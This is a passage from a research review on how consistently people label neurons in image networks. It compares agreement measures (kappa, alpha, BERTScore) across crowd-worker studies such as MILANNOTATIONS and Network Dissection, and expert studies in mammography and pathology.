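A single agreement figure can also hide large differences within a dataset. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes four annotators who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for replies that addressed the question, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up half the data. The annotators could tell evasive replies from the rest but could not rank the evasive ones consistently. Similarly, if a neuron-labelling study pools an early layer of colour detectors with a late layer of object detectors, agreement may be high simply because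 annotators can tell colours from objects, even if they can't agree on which object a neuron detects. Reporting agreement separately for each layer would reveal this.

### Comparing free-text labels

Kappa needs a fixed set of answers, which free-text labels don't provide. Three annotators might write "dog", "animal face" and "brown fur" for one neuron after noticing the same thing in its images. If every wording counts as a separate category, these labels count as complete disagreement. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives a real example, an AlexNet neuron whose three labels were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

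The simplest method is to count shared words, but this can give high scores to the wrong pairs. The label about whiskers shares no words with the one about radiating lines, but it shares three of its five words with "legs of birds and animals", which describes a different neuron. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from machine translation. When the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", two standard overlap measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

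BERTScore, the measure they propose, compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The program then compares every word in one label with every word in the other, using the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. It matches each word to its closest counterpart and averages these similarities, once in each direction. The two averages, P and R, combine into a final score:

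F = 2PR / (P + R)

Raw scores fall within a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline, b, by averaging the scores of a million pairs of random sentences from the web. They then rescale each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.89 would become 0.27. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the labels.

BERTScore can overstate or understate agreement. "Horizontal lines" and "vertical lines" would probably score high, because they share a word and the other two words occur in similar contexts, but they describe different neurons. "Dog" and "brown fur" would probably score much lower, even if both fit the pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on translations and image captions, which are usually full sentences. Human neuron labels average only about 4.5 words, so a single word can change the score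 a lot.

A rescaled BERTScore can't be interpreted as a kappa, although the formulas look alike. A kappa of 0.25 means that annotators achieved a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance, while a BERTScore of 0.25 means that their words were somewhat more similar than those of random web sentences. The two scales also have different zero points, and labels for two unrelated neurons may well score above the web baseline because neuron labels are short and reuse words such as "objects" and "animals". Researchers could get a fairer baseline by shuffling the labels among the neurons and scoring the mismatched pairs. Even then, a score of 1 would require nearly identical wording, whereas annotators can agree completely in different words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports agreement of about 0.2 in BERTScore, so Landis and Koch's scale for kappa doesn't apply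 to that number.

Researchers can also sort the labels into categories before calculating kappa or alpha. The result depends on how broad the categories are. "Dog" and "animal face" agree if both count as "animal", but not if the categories separate whole objects from object parts. Broader categories usually raise agreement, as Gustav and colleagues found when they merged several related cancers into one class, but not always. In another dataset that Artstein describes, annotators matched remarks to a detailed list of meanings. Alpha was 0.49 for the exact meaning but only 0.38 for the simpler question of whether the remark was on the list.

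Some labels fit more than one category, such as "plaid shirts and trees". *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to such cases and to categories nested within others. Alpha can also give partial credit, for example by treating "dog" as closer to "animal" than to "tree", but its value depends on the distances chosen. Sorting labels into categories is itself a judgement, so at least two people should do it independently. They should not know which labels belong to the same neuron, or they may be tempted to reconcile those labels.

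A final option is to ask a second group whether two labels mean the same thing. People can recognise paraphrases that a program would miss, but their answers depend on whether they see the pictures. They would probably say that "dog" and "brown fur" are different, but might call them equivalent when shown pictures of brown dogs, because both labels fit. Researchers should mix in pairs of labels from different neurons to learn how often raters wrongly judge labels equivalent. Without this check, a vague label such as "patterns" could seem to agree with almost any other label.

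### Error or ambiguity

All these measures fall when annotators disagree, whatever the reason. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) distinguishes errors, such as lapses of attention, from cases where several answers are plausible, which it calls human label variation. Such variation can be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated answers from language models. Annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

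Annotators may disagree because one of them has made an error, such as describing the sky outside the highlighted region. If the instructions don't say how specific to be, one may write "dog" and another "animal face" without either being wrong. Annotators can also disagree because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated attributes. One may then write "plaid shirts" and another "trees", and both are partly right.

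Better instructions can help separate these causes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers can generally resolve disagreement caused by error, by correcting mistakes or clarifying the task, but not disagreement inherent in the task. Asking for the most specific label that fits most of the images might lead annotators who wrote "dog" and "animal face" to agree on one label. It would not resolve a disagreement between "plaid shirts" and "trees", though asking annotators to list every theme might.

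More annotators also make it easier to tell mistakes from real disagreement. If nine out of ten write "plaid shirts" and one writes "trees", that one may have made a mistake, but an even split is unlikely to be an accident. With three annotators per neuron, as in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, a two-to-one split could be either. Agreement also depends on which annotators are chosen. Among five annotators in one study that Artstein cites, alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the pair.

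With enough repeated judgements, researchers can estimate the sources of disagreement statistically. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of an item, the stable habits of an annotator and the interaction between the two. For example, some neurons may be hard for everyone to label, some annotators may always prefer object names to textures, and a birdwatcher might be unusually specific only about neurons that respond to birds. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) avoids classifying variation as either error or information in advance. This seems wise for neurons, since the cause of variation may differ from one to the next.

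Much of this research concerns questions that may have no single right answer, such as which of two replies is better. With neurons, researchers can check a label by measuring the neuron's responses. If two annotators write "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk", both may have described the pictures correctly, but testing the neuron on images of window blinds can still show which label fits it better.

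## How far do independent annotators agree about the same neuron?

Three studies from 2017 to 2022 measured how far people agree about what activates part of an image network. Each measured a different kind of agreement, and their results are on different scales. People who described neurons in their own words scored only about 0.2 for agreement on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts. Raters who judged labels written by other people accepted between 76 and 91 per cent of them, depending on the layer. Annotators who sorted highlighted pictures into groups agreed on 78 per cent of the pictures.

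### Describing neurons freely

MILANNOTATIONS, the collection that accompanies *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, contains three labels for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. Two copies of AlexNet and two of the much deeper ResNet152 classify images, while two copies of BigGAN generate them. In each pair, one copy learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of scenes. The seventh network, DINO, is a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on convolutional layers.

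Each label is one sentence written by one crowd worker about the neuron's top-activating images. The short qualification test could screen out people who misunderstood the task, but its two examples could hardly teach workers how specific their labels should be.

For one ResNet152 neuron, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". They may all have noticed the same shape, with one worker naming it, another listing things that had it, and the third mentioning only snakes. Still, the labels have no words in common, and they imply different responses to a picture of a drinking straw. The labels agreed much more closely for an AlexNet neuron, where workers wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs".

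Average agreement was 0.25 and 0.27 for the two copies of AlexNet, 0.26 and 0.24 for BigGAN, 0.23 for DINO, and 0.21 and 0.17 for ResNet152. The researchers suggest that some networks have clearer top images than others. Vocabulary may also affect agreement, because the more words people choose from, the less likely they are to choose similar ones, even when they have noticed the same thing. Workers used 1,970 different words for the last block of the scene-trained ResNet152 and 1,062 for the first block of the scene-trained BigGAN, although each block has 2,048 neurons.

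### Why a program scored higher than people

The researchers used these descriptions to train MILAN, a program that writes labels for new neurons. MILAN first proposes 50 descriptions that a person would be likely to write for a neuron's images. It then ranks them by this score:

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person who saw the highlighted images E would write description d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the second term lowers the ranking of stock phrases.

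To test MILAN, the researchers trained it on six of the networks and had it label the neurons of the seventh, repeating this for each of the four classifiers. They also scored the labels from Network Dissection, the algorithm that matches neurons to a fixed vocabulary. All the figures below are BERTScores.

| Network | Agreement among people | MILAN and people | Network Dissection and people |
|---|---|---|---|
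| AlexNet, objects | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, objects | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ResNet152, scenes | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

On all four networks, MILAN's labels scored higher against the human labels than the human labels did against each other. Even Network Dissection, which did not learn from these human labels, scored higher than people on both copies of ResNet152. These scores do not show that either program describes neurons better than a person does.

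The columns may not be comparable. Agreement among people is presumably an average over pairs of annotators. The programs' scores are "relative to the human annotations", which could mean a label's average similarity to the three human labels or its similarity to the closest one. If a label from MILAN scored 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 against the three, its average would be 0.25, no better than a typical person's, but its best match would be 0.45. For a fair comparison, researchers could set aside one human label at a time and score both that label and MILAN's against the remaining two, using the same rule.

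Even with identical scoring, a program that has learned from many people has an advantage. It tends to produce what people typically write, and a typical label is closer to each person's label than those labels are to one another. A simplified model shows how large this effect can be. Represent each label as an arrow of length 1, and measure the similarity of two labels by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If annotators work independently and m is the average of all their arrows, then:

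- the average similarity between two annotators is |m|²
- the average similarity between an annotator and the typical label, which points in the direction of m, is |m|

In this model, if annotators agree with each other at 0.25, the typical label scores 0.5. The model doesn't predict real scores, because BERTScore compares labels word by word. But it shows that a program could far exceed human agreement without detecting anything people had missed.

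MILAN's wording is less varied than people's. Its labels averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and it used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. It labelled one neuron "similar color patterns" where a person had written "sea life". *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a competing method, describes MILAN's labels as sometimes very accurate but often too generic or even wrong. Short, general labels probably help MILAN's score, because they contain fewer details that could clash with a human description.

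Generic wording can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers removed the penalty on stock phrases, the scores fell on all four networks, for example from 0.37 to 0.31 on the scene-trained AlexNet. Making MILAN's descriptions more specific to the neuron therefore raised its scores somewhat. But a high score doesn't guarantee a correct label. MILAN labelled one neuron "diagonal lines" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and BERTScore would probably rate the two as similar.

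*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports that giving every neuron the same label, "depictions", matches MILANNOTATIONS better than the labels from any method the researchers tested. They suspect that annotators disagree so much that a word with almost no content is the safest label. The project's web page, Lily Weng Lab's *Quantitative Evaluations*, concludes that MILANNOTATIONS is too unreliable for comparing methods.

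The researchers have a stake in this conclusion, because their own method was among those that scored below "depictions". Still, a benchmark is clearly a poor way to rank labelling methods if giving every neuron the same label can win. This doesn't show that the human labels are poor. "Brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" are both far more informative about a neuron than "depictions", and the fault may lie in similarity measures that give vague nouns high scores. Showing people the images and asking which labels fit would test this directly. If they accepted the human labels and rejected "depictions", the fault would lie in the similarity measure.

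### Accepting someone else's label

Bau and colleagues had already run a test of this kind in 2017, to compare human labels with those from Network Dissection. The algorithm first marks the regions where a neuron responds most strongly. It then compares them with the regions that people have annotated with each concept in the Broden collection, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

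M is the region of an image where the neuron responds, L is the region annotated with the concept, and the sums run over the images. If the neuron responds to 100 pixels, the annotation covers 150 and the two share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that score exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size need to overlap by only about 8 per cent.

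The human labels described neurons in the scene-trained AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues had studied in 2014. According to their longer paper on Network Dissection, three people wrote a short phrase for each neuron and rated their confidence in it. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, when the three disagreed, the one with the highest confidence. This gave them one label per neuron but discarded the direct evidence of how often the three had agreed.

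Raters on Mechanical Turk then judged whether each of these labels was valid. The researchers kept only the 882 of 1,376 neurons whose labels passed. A second group of raters judged each remaining neuron's human and algorithm labels against its top images, without knowing the source of either label. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the published figures.

| Layer | Neurons with a validated label | Human labels accepted by second group | Algorithm's labels accepted | Neurons whose human label passed twice | Estimated kappa |
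|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 49% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 37% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 53% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 55% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 69% | 0.63 |

The acceptance rates for human labels look high partly because the second group saw only labels that other raters had already accepted. Of the 1,376 neurons, only a little over half had a human label that was accepted both times, and in the second layer 37 per cent did.

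The rates also include agreement by chance, which is high when raters accept most labels. A proper correction would require the second group's votes on the rejected labels as well. But a rough estimate is possible if the second group would have accepted the same share of all labels, p, as the first group did. If q is the share of validated labels that the second group accepted, Cohen's kappa simplifies to:

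κ = (q − p) / (1 − p)

For the last layer, p is 194/256, or 0.76, and q is 0.91, so kappa is about 0.63. For the other layers, kappa ranges from 0.45 to 0.56. These values suggest real but moderate agreement. They also weaken the apparent effect of depth. The last layer still has the highest kappa, but the fourth has the lowest, because raters accepted many labels there.

Agreement varied with the type of attribute. In the first layer, the second group accepted 92 per cent of the human labels for colour neurons but only 68 per cent for texture neurons. In the last layer, it accepted 96 per cent of the texture labels. Bau and colleagues conclude that people recognise and agree on objects and parts more readily than the shapes and textures of the lower layers. The texture figures suggest that the size of the visible region may matter too, since the patch that a first-layer neuron responds to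 may be too small to show a texture clearly.

The smaller categories rest on very little data. Raters accepted 86 per cent of the algorithm's labels for the 21 scene neurons in the last layer and 81 per cent of the human labels, a difference of one neuron. The published percentages all seem to correspond to whole numbers of neurons, which suggests that the researchers counted a single verdict per label. If so, we can't tell from the figures how often two raters would have agreed.

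The comparison with the algorithm also favours people, because the researchers left out 494 neurons whose human labels had failed, including any that the algorithm may have labelled well. Bau and colleagues attribute the algorithm's poor result in the first layer to Broden's few colour and texture terms. The gap there between 82 and 37 per cent is too wide to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how human and algorithmic labels would compare on all 96 neurons.

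Accepting a label is also easier than producing the same one independently, because annotators who are shown a phrase look for whatever fits it. Someone who would have written "brown snakes" might accept "long, thin objects" after looking at the pictures again.

### Sorting pictures into groups

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues asked in 2018 whether people group pictures in the same way, whatever they call the groups. Five annotators sorted 1,502 activation maps from 691 photographs of 12 bird species into groups and named each group. Each map showed which part of a photograph had contributed to the network's decision.

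These maps came from small extra networks rather than from raw neurons. For each species, the researchers trained one such network to compress 4,096 features of the classifier into five, and 11 of the 12 species were recognised exactly as accurately as by the original. They trained the five features to be as independent as possible, with only a few active in any one photograph. Ordinary neurons may be harder to sort, so the results are probably a favourable case.

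Annotators usually left 20 to 40 per cent of the maps unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that none did. Across pairs of annotators, the Jaccard index, which is the number of maps both named divided by the number at least one named, averaged 0.79.

The researchers counted how many maps each of one annotator's groups shared with each of the other annotator's groups. They then paired the groups so that the total number of maps shared within pairs was as large as possible. Agreement is this total divided by the number of maps that both annotators had named.

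The 2019 version of the study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues gives the example of two annotators who had 56 named maps in common. One-to-one matching paired "open wing" with "wing" (23 shared maps), "eye" with "eye" (12) and "nose" with "beak" (7). These pairs cover 42 of the 56 maps, an agreement of 0.75.

Looser matching lets one group correspond to several smaller ones, so "wing" can match both "open wing" and "lower body", and "eye" can match "eye", "head" and "head & wing". This adds 12 matched maps and raises agreement to 54 of 56, or 0.96. Counting a difference in detail as agreement is reasonable if one annotator simply made finer distinctions. It is less convincing when the names don't fit, since a lower body is not part of a wing.

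Over all species and pairs of annotators, agreement averaged 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 with splitting. The one-to-one figure ranged from 0.69 for the mallard and the common tern to 0.96 for the red-winged blackbird. One pair of annotators reached only 0.52 on the green-tailed towhee.

The researchers did not correct these figures for chance agreement, which can be high when one group is large. If two annotators each put a random 80 per cent of the maps into one group, about 64 per cent of the maps would be in both groups. Some groups were probably that large. With one annotator's names, the explanation for 88 per cent of the black-capped vireo photographs was just the word "eye".

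Annotators agreed less on the names than on the groups. Among maps in matched groups, weighted by the size of the overlap, only 57 per cent had names that the researchers considered equivalent, such as "beak" and "nose". The rate ranged from 30 per cent for the towhee to 98 per cent for the red-winged blackbird. When the researchers also accepted names where one covers part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", the average rose to 98 per cent. That standard is very loose, because a name as broad as "body" covers most parts of a bird. A few matched groups still failed it, including "tail" with "wing" and "eye and beak" with "body".

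Combining the results for groups and words gives a stricter measure. Only about 45 per cent of the maps that two annotators both named were in one-to-one matched groups with equivalent names. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues warn that the words are not consistent enough to trust, but they are optimistic about developing a shared set of visual concepts.

Annotators may also agree about the pictures and still not know what to call the feature. On average, only about 57 per cent of the named maps from one feature ended up in the same group. If annotators had been limited to one label per feature, they would have had to ignore many of its maps or choose a broader name. The bird study avoided this by letting them name the maps directly.

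### What agreement depends on

The task alone can produce most of the difference in agreement between the three studies. Suppose one annotator thinks the fourth-layer AlexNet neuron detects "horizontal lines" and another thinks it detects "crosswalks". If they write their labels independently, the labels may score low on text similarity. If each judges the other's label against the top images, both may accept it. If they sort those images, mixed with pictures of faces and trees, they may group exactly the same ones and agree perfectly. Their opinions of the neuron are the same in all three cases, so the low BERTScores in MILANNOTATIONS don't prove that its workers were less careful than those in the other studies.

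Some disagreement, however, is carelessness. In 27 per cent of the 3,000 responses to the crowd experiment for *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, the worker picked as best a label that was not among those they had rated highest. The researchers discarded those responses. Asking yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) used them and reports Fleiss' kappas of only 0.19 and 0.27 for crowd workers, compared with 0.77 for three of its own researchers on a small test set.

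The evidence on whether agreement varies by layer is mixed. Raters in the Network Dissection study accepted human labels most often in the last convolutional layer, where many neurons respond to objects. If people also described objects more consistently, ResNet152 should have had high agreement in MILANNOTATIONS, because more than half of its labelled neurons are in its last block, but it had the lowest agreement of any network. This may be because people easily recognise an object when someone else names it but name it in different ways themselves, such as "terrier", "dog" or "animal face". MILANNOTATIONS reports agreement only for whole networks, so we can't tell whether the last block was responsible. The two studies also used different networks, which makes the conflict hard to resolve.

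The bird study gives the clearest evidence of how the level of detail affects agreement, because the researchers changed only the standard for agreement and kept the same annotators and pictures. Allowing groups to split raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.91, and accepting partial overlap in meaning raised the match between names from 57 to 98 per cent. People may therefore agree well enough to establish that a feature responds to something around a bird's head, but not to settle whether it should be called "eye", "beak" or "head". If an explanation depends on that distinction, researchers need to tell annotators in advance how specific to be and measure agreement at that level.

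## Do domain experts label network features more reliably?

Unlike crowd workers, medical experts have agreed names for what they see. Breast radiologists, for instance, use a standard lexicon called BI-RADS to describe masses, calcifications (calcium deposits) and other findings. One crowd worker in MILANNOTATIONS described a pattern as "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". If such lines radiated from a mass on a mammogram, most radiologists would probably write "spiculation".

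It is plausible that experts label network features more consistently than crowd workers do, but the main medical studies don't show it. None of them had experts and crowd workers label the same neurons. The mammography studies had experts name neurons but did not report how often the experts agreed. The pathology studies report agreement, but on images that don't represent single neurons.

### Naming neurons in mammography networks

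Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, trained four convolutional networks to detect cancer in patches of mammograms. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all authors of the paper, then examined the patches that most strongly activated each neuron. They could also open the full mammogram to see where a patch came from. On a form, they recorded whether the patches showed anything recognisable, what it was, and how it related to breast cancer. They could describe several phenomena for one neuron, or none.

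The experts' labels included "masses with spiculated edge" and "fatty breast texture". Wu and colleagues compared the labels of 134 neurons with BI-RADS and found considerable overlap, although the networks had learned only from whether a patch showed cancer. Some neurons had no clear connection with cancer, and others responded to a mix of features, such as masses and calcifications. Wu and colleagues don't report how many neurons fell into each group. They had also picked some neurons because the top patches mostly showed cancer, which probably increased the overlap.

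In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet152 to classify patches as normal, benign or malignant. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to label by hand, so they selected the 60 that most often strongly influenced the network's decisions. They measured influence as a neuron's highest activation on an image times its weight for the class. A radiologist and a medical physicist examined the 60 neurons, and at least one of the two experts named a medical phenomenon for 45 of them.

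The experts named 45 neurons between them, or 75 per cent, but this figure doesn't measure how often they agreed. Both might have named the same 45, or one might have named 30 and the other a different 15. Neither paper's main text reports how often the experts agreed that a neuron was nameable, or how often they gave it the same name. Influential neurons may also be easier for a radiologist to name than the other 1,988.

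*DeepMiner* compares the experts' labels with radiologists' written reports. For each mammogram in a separate set, the researchers calculated the word-by-word cosine similarity between the label of the most influential neuron and the report. The average was 0.627, and it fell to 0.533 when they used the eight most influential neurons. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because mammography reports reuse words such as "mass" and "calcification".

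### Pathologists and generated images

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, an earlier version of their pathology paper, report how far four pathologists agreed about real and generated images of tissue. The network was UNI, a vision transformer for pathology images, with an added layer that sorted small patches of tissue into classes. The pathologists judged three kinds of image:

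- **Real patches** came from scanned slides.
- **Class visualisations** are feature visualisations optimised for one of the network's output classes instead of a neuron.
- **Activation atlas cells** show averages. The researchers arranged the network's responses to many patches on a grid, with similar ones close together. They averaged the responses in each cell and generated an image that would produce the average.

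The pathologists worked separately and saw the images in random order, without knowing the reference class. For each image they chose a class from a fixed list or marked it as uncertain. The table shows their agreement, and its merged rows count all adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming tissue) as one category.

| Images | Categories | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patches, tissue types | 9 | 0.75 | not given |
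| Class visualisations, tissue types | 9 | 0.31 | not given |
| Atlas, tissue types | 9 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Atlas, five cancers | 5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Atlas, five cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Atlas, eight cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Atlas, eleven cancers | 11 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Atlas, eleven cancers, adenocarcinomas merged | 7 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With the same pathologists and the same nine tissue types, agreement (kappa) fell from 0.75 on real patches to 0.31 on class visualisations. The pathologists had particular trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour. In the published version, Gustav and colleagues note that the colours in class visualisations don't correspond to the stain on real slides, so the pathologists may have lost a familiar cue. Agreement and accuracy were also higher on real patches in all 42 comparisons.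 Medical training therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on artificial images, and researchers who ask experts to label neurons should probably show them real patches as well.

Agreement also depended on how finely the cancers were divided. In the five-cancer atlas, merging the adenocarcinomas combined only colon and rectal cancer, but it raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.82. The number of categories can't fully explain agreement, because the merged eight-cancer atlas also had four categories and its kappa was only 0.30. Two of those four were kidney cancers, which may be hard to tell apart in generated images. Another was "adenocarcinoma", which combined five of the eight cancers and may have lowered kappa by making one answer very common.

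The fixed list of classes may have caused some of the disagreement. Adenocarcinomas of the colon, lung and prostate share a glandular structure, which the class visualisations reproduced. All four pathologists could have recognised glands in an image and still disagreed, because the list had no entry for "glands" and they had to guess the organ. The study therefore tests whether pathologists sort images into the same given classes, not whether they would describe the images in the same words.

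Some evidence suggests that the pathologists' shared judgements reflected what the network encoded. Gustav and colleagues also assigned each atlas cell the class to which its activations contributed most. For tissue types, these automatic labels agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. But only one of the four pathologists was board-certified, and nobody without medical training judged the same images, so we can't tell from this study how much their training helped.

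### Learning a feature from examples

Pathologists have also learned to recognise the tumour adipose feature, which was identified by a machine. This tests whether experts can apply an unfamiliar visual category consistently after seeing examples, but not how reliably they label neurons, because the feature is a cluster of image patches rather than a neuron.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues describe a system that predicts survival from slides of tumour tissue. To find out what its predictions depended on, they used another network to measure how similar patches of the slides looked, and sorted the patches into 200 clusters. The cluster with the highest predicted risk showed small clumps of tumour cells next to fat.

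Two pathologists and three other members of the research team studied 50 patches from this cluster and practised on 50 more with feedback. They then judged whether each of 200 new patches showed the feature. According to the clustering algorithm, half of them did. The pathologists matched the algorithm on 87.0 and 90.5 per cent of patches, and the other three on 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 per cent.

Training in pathology gave no visible advantage here, but five people are too few to be conclusive. The three without it were also hardly laypeople, since they worked on the project. Familiarity with the task may matter as much as medical knowledge. In *Beyond Top Activations*, too, agreement was far higher among the researchers than among the crowd workers.

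The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5 per cent of the patches, more than either agreed with the algorithm. They differed from the algorithm on 26 and 19 patches and from each other on 13, so both disagreed with the algorithm on (26 + 19 − 13) / 2 = 16 patches. If their disagreements with the algorithm had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on only two or three patches. Some of the 16 may have been borderline, and the pathologists may also have shared an idea of the feature, such as "tumour touching fat", that didn't quite match the cluster. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that the algorithm grouped patches by visual similarity, not by medical concept, so the pathologists' idea may have been the more coherent one.

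L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested the feature on whole cases from another hospital. Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years of experience studied and discussed the example patches, then practised together on archived cases. They then separately scored slides from 258 patients, rating the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

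The two pathologists gave the same score in 72 per cent of cases. When the researchers reduced the scores to widespread or not widespread, agreement rose to 90 per cent (kappa 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.80). That compares well with agreement on established features of colon cancer. L’Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for invasion of small vessels on routinely stained slides, and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, where small groups of cells break away from the tumour. But the two pathologists had calibrated their scores with each other, so others who learned only from the examples might agree less.

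The pathologists' scores also predicted survival. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature had a death rate 1.87 times that of patients without it. This is good evidence that the pathologists had learned to recognise something medically relevant, not just to agree with each other. It is weaker evidence about what the original system relied on, because the scores could predict survival even if the system used other cues.

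The feature may have been easier to learn than most because it was close to an existing medical concept. Pathologists had independently described a pattern in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no connective tissue between them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) finds striking similarities between the feature and this pattern. The result may not extend to features unlike anything pathologists have been trained to recognise.

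### Features outside the medical vocabulary

A shared vocabulary could also lead experts to agree on the wrong label, if they fit unfamiliar patterns into diagnoses they know. The form in the mammography studies may have encouraged this, because it included a question about how each phenomenon related to cancer. Some of the labels in *DeepMiner* contain a diagnosis, such as "benign vascular calcifications" and "malignant pleomorphic calcifications". A neuron might respond to small bright spots of a certain size whether or not they are malignant, and neither label would show that.

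In one error, the network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the neuron that contributed most to the decision had the label "calcified vessels", a benign finding. Wu and colleagues suggest that the label helps explain the error. But the neuron may respond to something else that calcified vessels and some cancers have in common, and the medical term makes Wu and colleagues' explanation seem more certain than it is.

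Experts may also discard neurons that make no medical sense to them. In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, then approximated its decisions with a short set of rules based on five neurons. An experienced medical professional found no meaningful connection between three of these neurons and the diagnosis. The researchers removed those three and added two that the professional could plausibly link to the diagnosis.

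The new rules detected the disease about as well as the old ones, but they matched the network's decisions slightly less often, in 97.0 instead of 98.2 per cent of cases. Two of the discarded neurons responded to the area around the right collarbone, which Ngan and colleagues suggest may show how the patient was positioned for the X-ray. If the network relies on positioning, an audit should detect that, but the revised rules no longer include it. The reviewer made no mistake, since the aim was to bring the rules into line with medical practice rather than to describe the network accurately.

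Leaving neurons unnamed may sometimes do little harm. Ngan and colleagues also built rules using only neurons that matched no part of the anatomy. These rules detected 48.5 per cent of the patients with fluid and correctly classified 64.0 per cent of the healthy ones, not much better than guessing. Such neurons seem to have carried little information about the disease in that network.

Experts also do not always stay within their official terms. In the first mammography study, they labelled one neuron "pectoralis muscle", which the researchers could not assign to any BI-RADS category. The experts could use this label because they wrote their labels freely, whereas the pathologists could only have marked such an image as uncertain or picked the nearest class.

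None of these studies measured how often experts mistake an unfamiliar feature for a known one. Researchers could measure this by adding an artificial mark to the scans of patients with one disease and training a network on them. If some neurons learned to detect the mark, experts and laypeople could label those neurons separately, and the researchers would know which labels were right.

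## How can noisy ratings be corrected, and can machines replace the raters?

Few research teams can hire radiologists or pathologists to rate thousands of labels, so they usually turn to crowd workers, who make more mistakes. Researchers can compensate by combining several answers per picture, choosing carefully which pictures to show, and automating part of the work. *Beyond Top Activations* uses all three methods in a study with 540,000 ratings.

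### The rating task

Each worker on Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 pictures, and ticked those that showed the labelled attribute. The researchers then compared the ticks with the neuron's activations, so workers did not have to judge the neuron itself. A task took about 15 seconds and paid 5 cents, and the platform charged another cent.

The study covers 100 randomly chosen neurons from a late layer of each of two networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer. Workers rated labels from five automatic methods:

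- CLIP-Dissect uses a model that scores how well pictures match words, and picks the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations.
- INVERT picks the concept whose images the neuron best separates from all others.
- Describe-and-Dissect, the method from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, captions the top-activating images and summarises the captions.
- MAIA uses a language model that can run experiments on the neuron, for example with edited pictures.
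- Linear Explanations fits a weighted sum of concepts to the neuron's whole range of activation, though in this comparison it could use only one concept.

Three workers judged each of 180 pictures for every combination of neuron and label. The researchers used the answers to estimate the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the attribute across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

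ρ = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ

Here n is the number of images, aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the image shows the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Both aᵢ and cᵢ are standardised by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlation falls when the neuron responds weakly to images that show the attribute or strongly to images that don't.

### Careless workers and unclear labels

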